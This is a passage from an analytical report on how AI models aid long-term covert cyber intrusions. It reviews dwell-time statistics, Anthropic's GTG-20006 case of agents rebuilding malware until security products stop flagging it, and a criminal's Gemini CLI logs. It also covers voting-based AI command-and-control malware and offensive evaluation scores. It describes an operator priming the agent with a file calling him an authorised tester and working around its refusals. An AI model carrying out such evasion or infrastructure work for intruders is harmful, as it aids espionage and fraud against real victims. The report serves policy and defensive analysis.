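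Comparing 393 days directly with 122 is also misleading, because the first figure is a mean, which a few very long stays can pull up, and the second is a median. The BRICKSTORM figure is also imprecise, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days and investigators often couldn't find out how the intruders had first got in. Some of the start dates behind the average therefore presumably mark only the earliest trace that survived.

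All these figures leave out undiscovered intrusions. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports Google's warning that companies may keep discovering traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two years. An intrusion's full length can't be measured until it ends, so the longest intrusions are the most likely to be missing.

For AI policy, the figures are most useful as a baseline. Mandiant saw attackers using AI in 2025 but did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The best human teams could therefore already keep access for a year or more without depending on AI. There is more room for uplift among mediocre teams, for whom even the espionage median of four months would be a great improvement.

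### The survival arithmetic

A simple model shows why a skill that matters over months is hard to observe in a day. Suppose the defender has a chance h of discovering the intrusion on any given day, and discovery ends the intruder's access. The intruder then keeps access through one day with probability 1 − h, and through T days in a row with probability (1 − h)^T.

Suppose one team faces a daily risk of 1 per cent and a more careful team faces 0.1 per cent. The last column of the table covers roughly the eight months of the ministry's negotiation.

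| Daily chance of discovery | Survives 1 day | Survives 30 days | Survives 180 days | Survives 240 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 74% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 97% | 84% | 79% |

The careful team is about nine times as likely to last the whole negotiation. In a one-day test, however, it would pass 99.9 per cent of the time and the other team 99 per cent, so telling them apart reliably would take many more test days. If the daily risk were constant, Mandiant's espionage median of 122 days would correspond to a risk of about 0.6 per cent a day, and the global median of 14 days to nearly 5 per cent.

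The formula assumes that the risk is the same every day and that each day is independent of the others, but neither is true with real defenders. The risk at the ministry might be low for weeks and then jump when a new security manager orders an audit. It also depends on what the team did the day before, because an analyst who has noticed one odd login will look harder for the next. And if the ministry deletes its logs after 90 days, a team that survives that long no longer has to worry about the records of its original break-in.

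Intruders' risk of being found sometimes rises sharply across many victims at once. When Mandiant published its BRICKSTORM findings, it also released a free tool for detecting the backdoor. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told The Stack he expected many organisations that searched their networks to find that the group using it had been there "for some time". A team with fifty victims could operate fairly safely for fifty days, then lose much of its access within a week.

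The average risk of discovery can also fall without any change by defenders. Suppose half of a group's victims have a 1 per cent daily chance of finding it and the other half have a 0.1 per cent chance. The average starts at 0.55 per cent. After 180 days, most of the vigilant victims have found the intruders, so most of the remaining intrusions are at the negligent ones, and the average is down to about 0.25 per cent. A long average stay may therefore reflect a good choice of victims as much as good tradecraft. The BRICKSTORM intruders made a similar choice when they put their backdoors on devices that nobody monitored.

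Finally, the formula assumes that discovery ends the team's access, which backups are meant to prevent. But backups also make discovery more likely. If each of three footholds independently has a 0.1 per cent daily chance of being noticed, the chance that all three go unnoticed for 180 days is 58 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for one. In return, the team is less likely to lose all its access when it is caught. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether finding one foothold leads the defender to the others, which depends on how different the footholds are and how little the team uses the spare ones.

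### GTG-20006

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for an espionage group that used Anthropic's Claude models at every stage of its operations. Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. At least one of GTG-20006's operators spoke Russian. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

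The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware. If one could, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware without waiting for a person. The group designed them to repeat this until no product detected the new version, which then went onto a disposable server ready for use. Anthropic also reports that the group monitored its implants (malware already inside a victim's network). When security products flagged these, the group used Claude to identify and change the detected parts, then redeploy the malware.

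Some of the group's malware also blocked security updates on the victim's computer. If a security company learned to recognise the malware a week later, the infected computer would never receive the signature, the pattern that identifies the malicious file.

The group used different automated methods to keep access to cloud accounts. It registered its own devices in the victim's tenant, the area of a cloud service that belongs to one organisation. MITRE lists device registration as a persistence technique because it can make an intruder's machine look like one the organisation has approved. Scheduled jobs also ran without human involvement to renew stolen access tokens, which keep a user signed in without a password, and to collect files from victims' cloud storage.

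According to Anthropic, a human still made each decision about whom to target, and the operators directed Claude when it ran commands and moved through victims' networks. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic describes the human as mainly refining the instructions that drove the workflows. These descriptions may refer to different parts of the operation, but they leave some doubt about how closely anyone supervised the parts that maintained access.

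Before AI, a defender who learned to recognise a group's malware forced the group to spend time and money rebuilding it. Anthropic argues that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", and that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them.

The caution is justified, because Anthropic observed only that a group built and ran a repair process. To show that the process outpaces defenders, Anthropic would need to compare how long a rebuild takes with how long a security company takes to respond, and it gives neither time. It also doesn't say how many rounds of repair the agents completed or how long a repaired implant went undetected.

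The argument also applies mainly to static detection, which recognises a known file or address. Rebuilding a program changes the file but not necessarily what the intruder does with it. An unfamiliar device registered in the ministry's tenant can still look suspicious however often the agents rewrite the malware. Yoder and colleagues advise defenders to search for such patterns of behaviour because the BRICKSTORM intruders never reused a malware sample in any of the cases Mandiant investigated. Skilled teams could already avoid signatures, and AI may only have made this easier.

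GTG-20006 is therefore weak evidence that Claude expands what an attacker can achieve. If the group is Midnight Blizzard, it probably knew how to keep access long before it used Claude, and mostly gained speed and labour. Anthropic's report of a lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, is more suggestive. This person used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations they were tracking. They hid a backdoor among one website's font files and tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring the site would also restore the infection. Planning for the victim's clean-up is quite advanced for one person, though Anthropic doesn't say how much of the idea came from Claude.

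### Persistence without human direction

None of these cases shows a model keeping access for months without human direction. Anthropic doesn't say how long GTG-20006 kept access to any of its victims. Other groups ran the most autonomous operations in its report, which lasted "hours or days at a time". The scheduled jobs could have run for longer, but renewing a token every few hours depends more on a timer than on judgement.

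The repair process is more impressive, but it had an unusually clear goal. A security product either flags a file or it doesn't, so an agent can keep making changes until the warning disappears. This is closer to a puzzle task than to the problem the BRICKSTORM intruders faced when their victim began to investigate. They couldn't tell whether a silent backdoor on that particular server was the right choice, and they wouldn't find out for months.

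Still, automation has advanced since early 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues catalogued real attempts to misuse AI, and their examples from the installation stage were requests for single steps, such as silently deploying an Outlook plug-in, but they thought models had significant potential in persistence. GTG-20006 joined such steps into a process that could detect and correct failures. It did so without Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which Anthropic says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

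A model might not need to work continuously to keep the ministry team's access for eight months. On most days it would only need to check that the accounts still worked, and GTG-20006 has already automated much of that kind of upkeep. The few difficult days would be those when the IT department replaced the laptops or the analyst started asking questions. Anthropic's report doesn't describe a model handling a day like that alone.

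## Covert infrastructure: servers, relays, accounts and personas

The ministry team can also run into problems when nothing has changed at the ministry. If a hosting company closes the team's server, someone has to configure a replacement, and also open and pay for a new account without making the company suspicious. At least one criminal has had an AI agent do the configuration. There is much less evidence on whether AI helps with the other tasks, and OpenAI's tests of command and control don't cover them.

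### Four functions

An operation needs infrastructure to reach the victim, pass orders to the machines it controls, receive what they send back, and hide the operator from investigators. Careful teams spread these functions over several machines and accounts. If the ministry team used a single rented server for all of them, an analyst who found that server would have found all of the team's infrastructure, and the rental record might lead to the team.

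Defining covert infrastructure by these functions works better than listing equipment. A list of servers and domains would miss a hacked home router, a chat account that receives stolen files, or a victim's own software once an intruder has learned to send commands through it.

Command and control (C2) is only the technical channel. The work around it consists of getting domains, hosting, accounts and a means of payment, and inventing their supposed owners. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026) follows MITRE in separating the channel from this work. The advisory classifies hacking routers and renting servers as Resource Development, and passing traffic through them as Command and Control.

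A model could be excellent at setting up a communication channel and useless at acquiring accounts, or the reverse, because the two tasks fail for different reasons. A channel fails when a firewall blocks it, and an AI agent can diagnose that kind of problem by trying things. An attempt to open a hosting account might fail because the company has seen the same invented biography before.

### Shared relay networks

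Some state groups no longer acquire much of their infrastructure themselves. The NCSC and its partners in nine other countries believe most China-linked groups have switched from obtaining their own servers to using large networks of hacked devices, mainly home and small-office routers. Security companies call these operational relay box networks.

The operator connects to an entry point, typically a rented virtual server. The traffic then passes through several hacked devices and leaves from one usually in the same region as the target. If the ministry team used such a network, the analyst might see a login from an ordinary household across town, whose owner would know nothing about it.

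Groups use these networks at every stage of an intrusion, from scanning a target to taking data out, and also to read about a victim online without leaving a trace. Some networks also have legitimate customers, whose traffic makes the intruders' traffic harder to pick out.

Specialists build and maintain relay networks. Raptor Train, a network managed by the Chinese company Integrity Technology Group, infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's threat-research arm, tracks a group it calls UAT-7810, which most likely sets up relay networks that other Chinese groups then use against valuable targets. UAT-7810 mostly breaks into unpatched wireless routers through publicly known flaws. Much of this work is ordinary, tedious engineering. For example, Talos found a small program that the group uses to check whether basic functions, such as printing "Hello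 World!", work on a hacked device. Talos suspects that the group isn't fully confident its main backdoor will run properly on that hardware.

Relay networks had weakened one of the defender's main tools before AI agents were much use to intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Rely on Covert Proxy Networks to Evade Detection* covers a May 2024 Mandiant report, which argued that these networks raise the cost of defence and complicate attribution. Mandiant calls the problem "IOC extinction". An IOC, or indicator of compromise, is a clue such as an address that a known intruder has used. Blocking that address does little good if the same group can return from any of several hundred thousand others, unrelated groups share them, and the list changes as people replace their routers.

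A team with access to a network like this probably gains little from an AI model that can set up a server, because a contractor has already built the infrastructure. The contractor might gain more from a model that can exploit known flaws, since building a relay network means using them to break into huge numbers of neglected devices. A model's exploitation scores are therefore relevant to this form of covert infrastructure, but they don't measure the model's ability to rent a server under a false name.

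### What OpenAI's C2 scenarios measure

The cyber range that OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex has two scenarios about command and control. In the basic one, the model has a new foothold in a network and must find out which communication channels the network allows. All four models in OpenAI's February 2026 comparison passed it.

The medium scenario adds an intermediate machine with an unstable connection. The model has to work through it to reach another machine and then gain higher privileges there. OpenAI describes the route as fairly simple but hard to carry out, because the model has to guess, wait, and check which channels still work. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass. Unlike most puzzle tasks, this scenario measures whether a model can keep an operation going when its connection keeps failing.

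OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex can "reliably coordinate" an unstable channel. The published result can't establish that, since a pass requires only one success in 16 trials. If each trial independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)^16. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of trials would pass about 81 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds in 5 per cent would pass about 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI also studied the trial transcripts, which may be why it chose the word "reliably", but it doesn't give the number of successes.

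The same arithmetic applies to the three older models that failed. A model with a 5 per cent success rate would fail all 16 trials 44 per cent of the time, so the difference between a pass and a fail could be smaller than it looks. The rate matters a great deal to the ministry team because, while a failed trial on the range has no lasting consequences, a team that loses its only channel to the ministry may not get another.

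As OpenAI describes them, neither scenario requires the model to acquire or disguise infrastructure, so both have the same gap as puzzle tasks. The "infrastructure-focused" scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex failed don't fill the gap, because they seem to concern the victim's infrastructure. In the scenario that best fits the phrase, the model must forge a certificate that the network trusts and redirect the network's traffic. Learning to do this would make a model better at intrusion but not at hiding who rents its servers.

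### Agents imitating known groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested AI attackers against AI defenders. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is the industry's term for a skilled and patient intruder. Claude Opus 4.6 played five well-documented groups, of which APT28, APT29 and Sandworm (APT44) are linked to Russia, APT41 to China, and Lazarus to North Korea. Each attacking agent received a description of its group based on MITRE's catalogue.

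The four lead authors are affiliated with Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes the agent framework and alias2-mini, one of the two defending models. Another author works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the simulated networks. The authors declare no competing interests, but Alias Robotics supplies alias2-mini to governments and other defenders, so it benefits commercially if the model performs well. The claim that alias2-mini was strategically equal to Opus 4.6 as a defender therefore deserves some caution.

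Each of the 20 experiments lasted about six hours, and the defender had a 30-minute head start to secure the network. Ten took place on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, few internal barriers and some default passwords. The other ten used a military scenario with about 15 machines belonging to two organisations, behind separate firewalls. The attackers won all ten company runs, taking control of between 2 and 12 machines, and the defenders won or drew all ten military runs.

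Two runs make the split slightly less clear than it appears from the totals. In one company run, the attacker took only the two firewalls, which Balassone and colleagues count as a compromise. In one military run, the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended, which they count as a marginal defence. They attribute the overall pattern to the layout of the networks. This is plausible, but the two networks also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of layout. Opus 4.6 also defended the company network better than alias2-mini, losing an average of 4.6 machines compared with 9.8.

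In 8 of the 10 company runs, the attackers took over Velociraptor, a tool the defender used to manage its own machines, and sent commands through it. One passage in the paper puts the figure at all ten. An attacker imitating Lazarus used this method to gain control of the whole network in 84 minutes, and the defender never noticed. None of the descriptions given to the agents mentioned the method.

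Under the functional definition, Velociraptor became part of the attackers' infrastructure. It relayed their commands, and the traffic didn't stand out because the defender trusted the tool. An intruder who can do this has less need for a control server that somebody might block. But the attackers could use Velociraptor this way because it still had its default password, and defenders who changed the password contained them. The tool also hides only the commands. The ministry team would still need to disguise where it connected from and where it sent the papers. The simulated networks had no internet connection, so the agents could not rent or register anything.

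Balassone and colleagues also compared each agent's actions with MITRE's profile of the group it was playing. On the company network, between 55 per cent (Lazarus) and 80 per cent (APT29) of the techniques they observed appeared in the group's profile. They argue from this that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups.

That figure is easy to misread because an agent can score well by doing a few things that nearly every intruder does. Across all the experiments, the agents used only 4 to 34 per cent of the techniques in their group's profile that the simulated network could support. All five simulated groups began by scanning and guessing passwords. Elsewhere in the paper, Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' footprints "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles", which fits the evidence better.

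The missing techniques included several that make a state group hard to catch. No agent encrypted its command channel, built custom malware or destroyed forensic evidence, even when its assigned group is known for such precautions. These omissions do little to promote the company's framework, so they are among the more credible results. However, they may partly reflect the instructions, since a model that doesn't hide its channel by default may still be able to when told. Balassone and colleagues plan to test prompts that focus on stealth.

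### A new control server in six minutes

The best record of AI helping with real covert infrastructure comes from files that a criminal himself exposed. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from a research team at the security company Trend Micro, analyses 200 logs of his work with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line AI agent, between 19 March and 21 April 2026. The criminal, a Russian speaker known as bandcampro, controlled eight computers in a dental clinic.

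Security products had started to block the connections between those computers and his server, so he decided to move to a new set-up. Gemini first summarised how the old one worked in a two-page guide. He then told Gemini in one line to study the migration. Gemini unpacked the software, started the new server and fixed the errors that came up, and the server was running six minutes later.

But none of his victims' computers had reconnected, as Gemini found when he came back from a break an hour and a half later. Gemini took another 52 minutes to work out that Cloudflare, which carried the traffic, was splitting it between the old server and the new one. He shut down the old server, and all the computers were back 2 hours and 40 minutes after he had started. This is still quick for someone who did none of the debugging, but for a defender, the longer figure is the better measure of how long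 a takedown lasts.

The six minutes also depended on preparation. Three text files, totalling about 5 kilobytes, contained everything a new session of the agent needed. One described the user to Gemini as an authorised security tester, and the other two contained instructions for running the operation and for rebuilding it elsewhere. TrendAI argues that such files make servers disposable and operators replaceable, because a person with little technical knowledge can pass them on in a message.

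The argument is fairly convincing for a small operation like this one. The server software was simple and had no features for evading detection, and TrendAI estimates that an experienced developer could have written it within a day. Bandcampro didn't have to find or pay that developer. He wrote 11 per cent of the text in the logs and Gemini wrote the rest. Gemini gave him substantial uplift, even though the resulting software was ordinary.

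It is less clear that the whole infrastructure was disposable. Cloudflare was dividing traffic between the two servers, which suggests that both used the same address. If so, his victims' computers could find the new server only because he still controlled that address and the account behind it. He would have lost an afternoon if a host had closed his server, but Cloudflare could probably have cut off his access to all eight computers by closing the account.

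The logs also show AI maintaining a persona. TrendAI's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes how bandcampro posed as an American military veteran on a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers, as part of a cryptocurrency fraud. He had run the channel since 2021, and from September 2025 he increasingly handed it over to AI, which wrote posts in the veteran's voice and helped him avoid Russian phrasing. The first night he left it to post automatically, it posted every 20 minutes until morning and used some Russian slang. Gemini then adjusted the schedule so that the veteran appeared to sleep at more believable times.

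Keeping up this persona takes a somewhat different skill from posing as a hosting company's customer. The veteran had to entertain people who wanted to believe in him, whereas a hosting company may ask for identity documents or a working bank card. Gemini also set up an anonymous proxy on a machine in the Netherlands during the same working day. TrendAI describes it setting up servers and account credentials, but not passing an identity check or creating a clean means of payment.

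Cases like this one probably overrepresent careless people. TrendAI could read the logs because bandcampro had left his working environment open to the internet. Another group's control server was also exposed, which let Trend Micro learn how that group's campaign had used an AI agent against six Mexican government bodies. A team that used AI just as heavily but secured its servers would be much less likely to appear in the public record.

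### Commercial models in place of a control server

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, Windows malware found by Cisco Talos that uses AI models in place of a server that issues orders. It is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Once installed, it is meant to query up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) about what to do next. Each model picks from a short menu that includes stealing data, injecting code into another program and securing persistence. The malware carries out the most popular choice, and DeepSeek's answer takes priority in a tie.

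Fetterman has no confirmation that anyone has used the implant. The copy that Talos examined had placeholders instead of the models' access keys, so he could confirm from the code how the decisions were supposed to work but never saw the whole process run. Clues in the file connected the developer to posts on criminal forums. According to SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote*, Talos believes the developer meant to offer the implant as a service, with each customer's keys built into their own copy.

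CLOSEDQUORUM does not need a conventional control server because AI models supply its orders. It does use an account on the chat service Discord to receive the stolen data and a log of the models' decisions. A customer would have to open accounts with Discord and up to four AI companies, or steal access to existing ones, without leaving a trail. Replacing a server with several accounts may or may not be an advantage.

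The CLOSEDQUORUM case also provides little evidence of how well models can command an intrusion. The model has so few actions to choose from that a programmer could instead write the malware to steal the passwords and then secure its access. A model's judgement would be more useful if it had to notice that an analyst was watching and decide to wait, but Talos's findings don't show CLOSEDQUORUM doing that.

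Defenders can't easily block the addresses the malware contacts, because many organisations use the same AI services and Discord legitimately. They can still look for an unfamiliar program that sends similar questions to several AI companies in quick succession. They can also inspect the file itself. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) explains how Talos searches malware for embedded prompts and AI companies' addresses, which ordinary malware has no reason to contain.

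### Disposable servers and dependence on providers

AI seems to make the technical side of covert infrastructure easier, at least for people who previously lacked the skill. Amateurs aren't the only ones who benefit, since GTG-20006, the espionage group in Anthropic's report, also automated some of its domain and hosting work. Taking down a server achieves less if attackers can rebuild it in minutes. If an agent can rewrite every component, defenders also lose the kind of reused parts that exposed the attackers who targeted Lockheed Martin in 2009, though they can still look for patterns of behaviour.

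In return, the intruder depends on an AI company that can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. How much this matters depends on when the intruder needs the model. If the ministry team uses a model only to build a server, the server keeps running after the AI company bans the team. Bandcampro typed even his routine commands to Gemini, so losing access would have interrupted his daily work until he found another agent. CLOSEDQUORUM would be even more exposed because it needs a usable answer for every decision. SC Media reports that refusals, usage limits, garbled answers or closed accounts could slow or stop it.

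Refusals have been a weak obstacle so far. When bandcampro asked Gemini for a program that would spread by itself through a network, it refused, and he moved on to something else. At other times it declined a task but suggested how he could do it by hand. In a study of how attackers use AI, Cisco Talos also found no sophisticated methods of getting around safeguards, which suggests that the attackers hadn't needed any.

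Bans are also less of a threat to someone who uses other people's accounts. TrendAI found that bandcampro had 73 Gemini access keys, probably stolen, and a program written by Gemini that rotated between them, so closing one would barely have slowed him down. OpenAI's restrictions on individual accounts, such as strikes and identity checks, are also less effective if the account belongs to somebody else. Stolen keys also make an AI company's logs less useful for identifying the user, though the content of the conversations may still reveal who it was.

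An intruder can avoid AI companies by running a model on their own hardware. The model might be weaker, and the intruder must also buy or rent the hardware discreetly. But Alias Robotics built alias2-mini to run on a customer's own machines, and with roughly 30 billion parameters it is small by current standards. Balassone and colleagues tested it only as a defender, so its results don't show how well a model of that size could manage an intruder's servers. For routine upkeep like bandcampro's, where the instructions fit on four printed pages, a fairly modest model might be enough.

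## Operational security and detection evasion

Detection evasion and operational security fail in different ways. Bandcampro left logs exposed on his own server, which the dental clinic's security products did not monitor, so the logs would have given him away even if he had got past every one of those products. Almost all the published AI test results concern detection evasion.

### How the two skills differ

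Detection evasion means getting past a specific defense at a specific moment, such as a scanner inspecting a file or a monitoring program checking a login. Operational security depends on how intruders behave throughout an operation and on whether anyone can later connect one of their actions to another.

Suppose a team has installed a backdoor on a trade ministry's computer. The backdoor passes every scan, the team copies documents out during office hours, and the ministry's analyst sees nothing unusual for eight months. But the operator who rented the control server gave the account a name he had used on a hobby forum nine years earlier. A researcher following that name for another reason could find the server, see that a ministry computer keeps contacting it, and call the ministry. The operation would then end even though the ministry's own monitoring had never detected it.

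If the operator rented servers for other operations under the reused name, the researcher can connect those too. Choosing a better name next time won't fix this, because the old records still exist. By contrast, a suspicious login that no monitor flags on the day usually becomes less of a risk to the operator as time passes and the ministry deletes its old logs.

The reverse can also happen. On the first day, a scanner might block a program that the team wrote only for this ministry and that contains nothing pointing to any other server or to the team. The team has then failed to evade detection but kept its operational security, because the ministry knows very little beyond the fact that somebody tried to get in.

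Operational security and detection evasion sometimes overlap. Volt Typhoon apparently avoided using stolen passwords outside office hours, which took discipline and was meant to avoid triggering alerts. The distinction still matters for AI because the two skills give an intruder very different feedback. GTG-20006's agents could test their malware against security products and rebuild it until nothing flagged it, but an operator has no similar way to test whether a researcher will link an account name to them a year later.

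An AI agent might be good at the routine part of operational security. It doesn't get tired, and it could check every new account name against those the team has already used. But it may also keep a complete written record of the operation, which would be a new kind of evidence for investigators to find.

### DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues tried to test both skills alongside the rest of an attack. Finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months, which keeps most people from attempting it. Their main argument is that if AI makes a difficult step like this easy, many more people can carry out the whole attack. They therefore set out to learn which steps require a lot of time and effort before choosing what to test.

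They started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat-intelligence group had catalogued and which came from over 20 countries. Using these, Mandiant's incident records and a public database of major incidents, they chose seven representative types of attack:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
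- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page for other visitors to run

Espionage isn't a separate type, though the ministry theft would combine at least two of these.

The catalogue's AI cases come from the activity of known hacking groups on Gemini, so a group that used Gemini without revealing its identity would not appear. The catalogue therefore probably underrepresents people with good operational security, and it can't show how much AI helps them.

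For the next step, a bottleneck analysis, ten of Google's offensive-security experts studied thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the Equifax data breach. For each stage of the attack chain, they estimated how many days a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI, and what else that person would have to buy. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the total resources.

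Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and reconnaissance in seven. Command and control was a bottleneck in only three and installation in two, at average costs of about $17,000 and $8,000 respectively. These figures may understate the cost of tradecraft, because the attack chain has no stage for staying hidden and the experts had no obvious place to include the cost of being careful for months.

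Some of that cost may have ended up in the last stage, actions on objectives. That stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage operation in which intruders hid a backdoor in a software company's updates. To raise the average that much, SolarWinds's final stage must have cost millions. Rodriguez and colleagues don't break the figure down, so the money may have gone on the number of victims rather than on stealth. Still, a survey made up mostly of shorter or noisier attacks is a poor basis for estimating the cost of a long, quiet one.

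Hiding is more prominent in the written list of bottlenecks. For malware, the list includes evading detection, maintaining persistence and keeping covert communication channels open. For denial of service, it includes hiding the source of the attack.

The evaluation tested the resource-intensive skills with 50 tasks from a company called Pattern Labs. The tasks were unpublished, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. Some involved exploiting a flaw in a single machine or service, and others attacking a simulated network. The evasion tasks required the model to get past defences such as endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that monitors individual computers for suspicious behaviour.

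Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 tasks in total, including both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40 per cent on operational security, 30 per cent on malware development, 11 per cent on reconnaissance and 6.25 per cent on exploiting vulnerabilities.

Rodriguez and colleagues don't give the number of tasks in each group. If no task belongs to two groups, the only whole numbers that fit both the percentages and the total are 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. Some tasks may belong to more than one group, since they describe each task as targeting at least one skill. If none do, the 40 per cent is very imprecise, because a model that solves 6 of 15 tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 65 per cent on tasks of that kind. One more success on exploitation would also have doubled the exploitation score.

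It is also unclear what the 40 per cent measures. The operational-security group combines avoiding discovery, avoiding attribution and adapting, without a separate score for each. Elsewhere, Rodriguez and colleagues describe evasion and operational security differently, as maintaining persistence and evading detection after gaining access.

Each task still ended with a flag, and no further operation followed. This format can test part of the skill, such as getting one program past one monitor, but not whether the model would reuse an account name from one operation to the next.

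Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the model couldn't give attackers a breakthrough. Their criticism that evaluations often overlook evasion and persistence still looks right, because little of OpenAI's testing a year later concerned hiding. Their claim that AI has significant potential in these areas is weaker, because it relies on a few tasks and a model that Google has since replaced. Later results from the same supplier of tasks suggest otherwise.

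### Irregular's evasion scores

Irregular, the company that tested Astra for OpenAI, describes itself as "formerly Pattern Labs" in its account of testing GPT-5. SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* names the company's founders as Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, whom Rodriguez and colleagues thank for access to the tasks. The same firm therefore wrote the tasks on which hiding looked easiest in 2025 and those on which it looks hardest in 2026. The two sets of tasks may differ, but readers can't check because Irregular publishes neither.

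Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes the company's short tests, called atomic tasks, as self-contained exercises in a single basic skill, designed by experts and kept private. They fall into three categories: attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion, which means avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools. In the runs whose set-up Irregular has described, a model gets up to 1,000 turns per task and succeeds if it retrieves a hidden flag. The score is the average success rate over repeated runs.

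OpenAI and Irregular have published these scores for a series of OpenAI models. The earliest scores in the table come from the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as quoted in *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a commentary on that model.

| Model | Network attack | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, first report | 79% | 80% | 49% |
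| GPT-5.2-Codex, repeated for comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex | 68% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as reported with Astra | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still scored highest on evasion of the three categories, as Gemini had. In the next row, the other two scores are roughly double, and evasion is six points higher. Evasion scores have since stayed between 48 and 56 per cent, while the other two have reached 100.

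Differences within that band are too small to interpret. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex scored the model at 49 per cent on evasion, and the later run scored it at 52. Sol's score fell from 56 to 51 between two reports. Neither Astra's one-point lead over Sol nor GPT-5.4 Thinking's 48 is therefore evidence of progress or decline.

### Why evasion looks stalled

Part of the change since 2025 is due to differences between the tests. Gemini had 30 commands per task, while the later models had up to 1,000 turns. DeepMind's category also included attribution and adaptation as well as detection, while Irregular's covers only detection.

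The mix of tasks changed too. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max faced 18 easy, 17 medium and 6 hard tasks, while OpenAI reports no easy, 17 medium and 5 hard tasks for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Removing easy tasks should lower a score, so models probably improved at evasion by more than the rise from 43 to 48 per cent between those two tests. The change in mix can't explain the flat scores since then, assuming the later reports use the same 22 tasks.

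Two tasks that Astra never solved may partly explain its 52 per cent average on evasion. Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. It averaged 100 per cent in the other two categories, so both unsolved tasks must be evasion tasks. If each task counts equally, there must be at least five evasion tasks for the average to reach 52 per cent. With exactly five, Astra solved the other three in about 87 per cent of runs, and with eight, it solved the other six in about 69 per cent. Astra might therefore be fairly dependable at most kinds of evasion but consistently fail at two.

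But the earlier models don't fit this explanation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved all 22 tasks at least once, although they averaged only 56 and 54 per cent on evasion. They could get past every one of these defences, but not reliably. Astra's failure to solve two tasks may even be bad luck. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a task will fail five tries in a row 59 per cent of the time, and Irregular doesn't publish how many tries each model had.

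The harness, the software through which a model runs commands and keeps track of its work, also varied. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's command-line tool with web search, but ran the two GPT-5.2 comparison models in Irregular's own harness. This difference makes small gaps between the models' results even less meaningful. It is a poor explanation for the plateau, because a bad harness would have to impair a model's evasion while still letting it solve everything else.

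Irregular found that Sol did worse when a task required quick decisions, and it had reported the same of earlier models. An agent that stops to think before each command may be too slow to evade a monitor that reacts in seconds, though the delay would not matter when the agent is studying a program for flaws.

Models might also refuse to help evade detection. This is unlikely to matter much for Sol, because Irregular tested it without the cyber safeguards in OpenAI's released product. Irregular doesn't say whether it tested Astra the same way. GPT-5.3-Codex often stopped early to ask for hints or because it had given up, but OpenAI reports that Irregular restarted it when this happened. It would also be odd for safety training to produce a model that wrote exploits on every run but refused to help with evasion, since OpenAI treats complex exploitation as at least as sensitive.

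The remaining explanation, and probably the main one, is that evasion is harder for these models to do reliably. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini often failed by mistyping an option or inventing one that didn't exist. Once models stopped making such mistakes and had many more turns, their exploitation scores could rise quickly. If Rodriguez and colleagues guessed right, evasion depended less on syntax, so fixing these mistakes would have helped it less.

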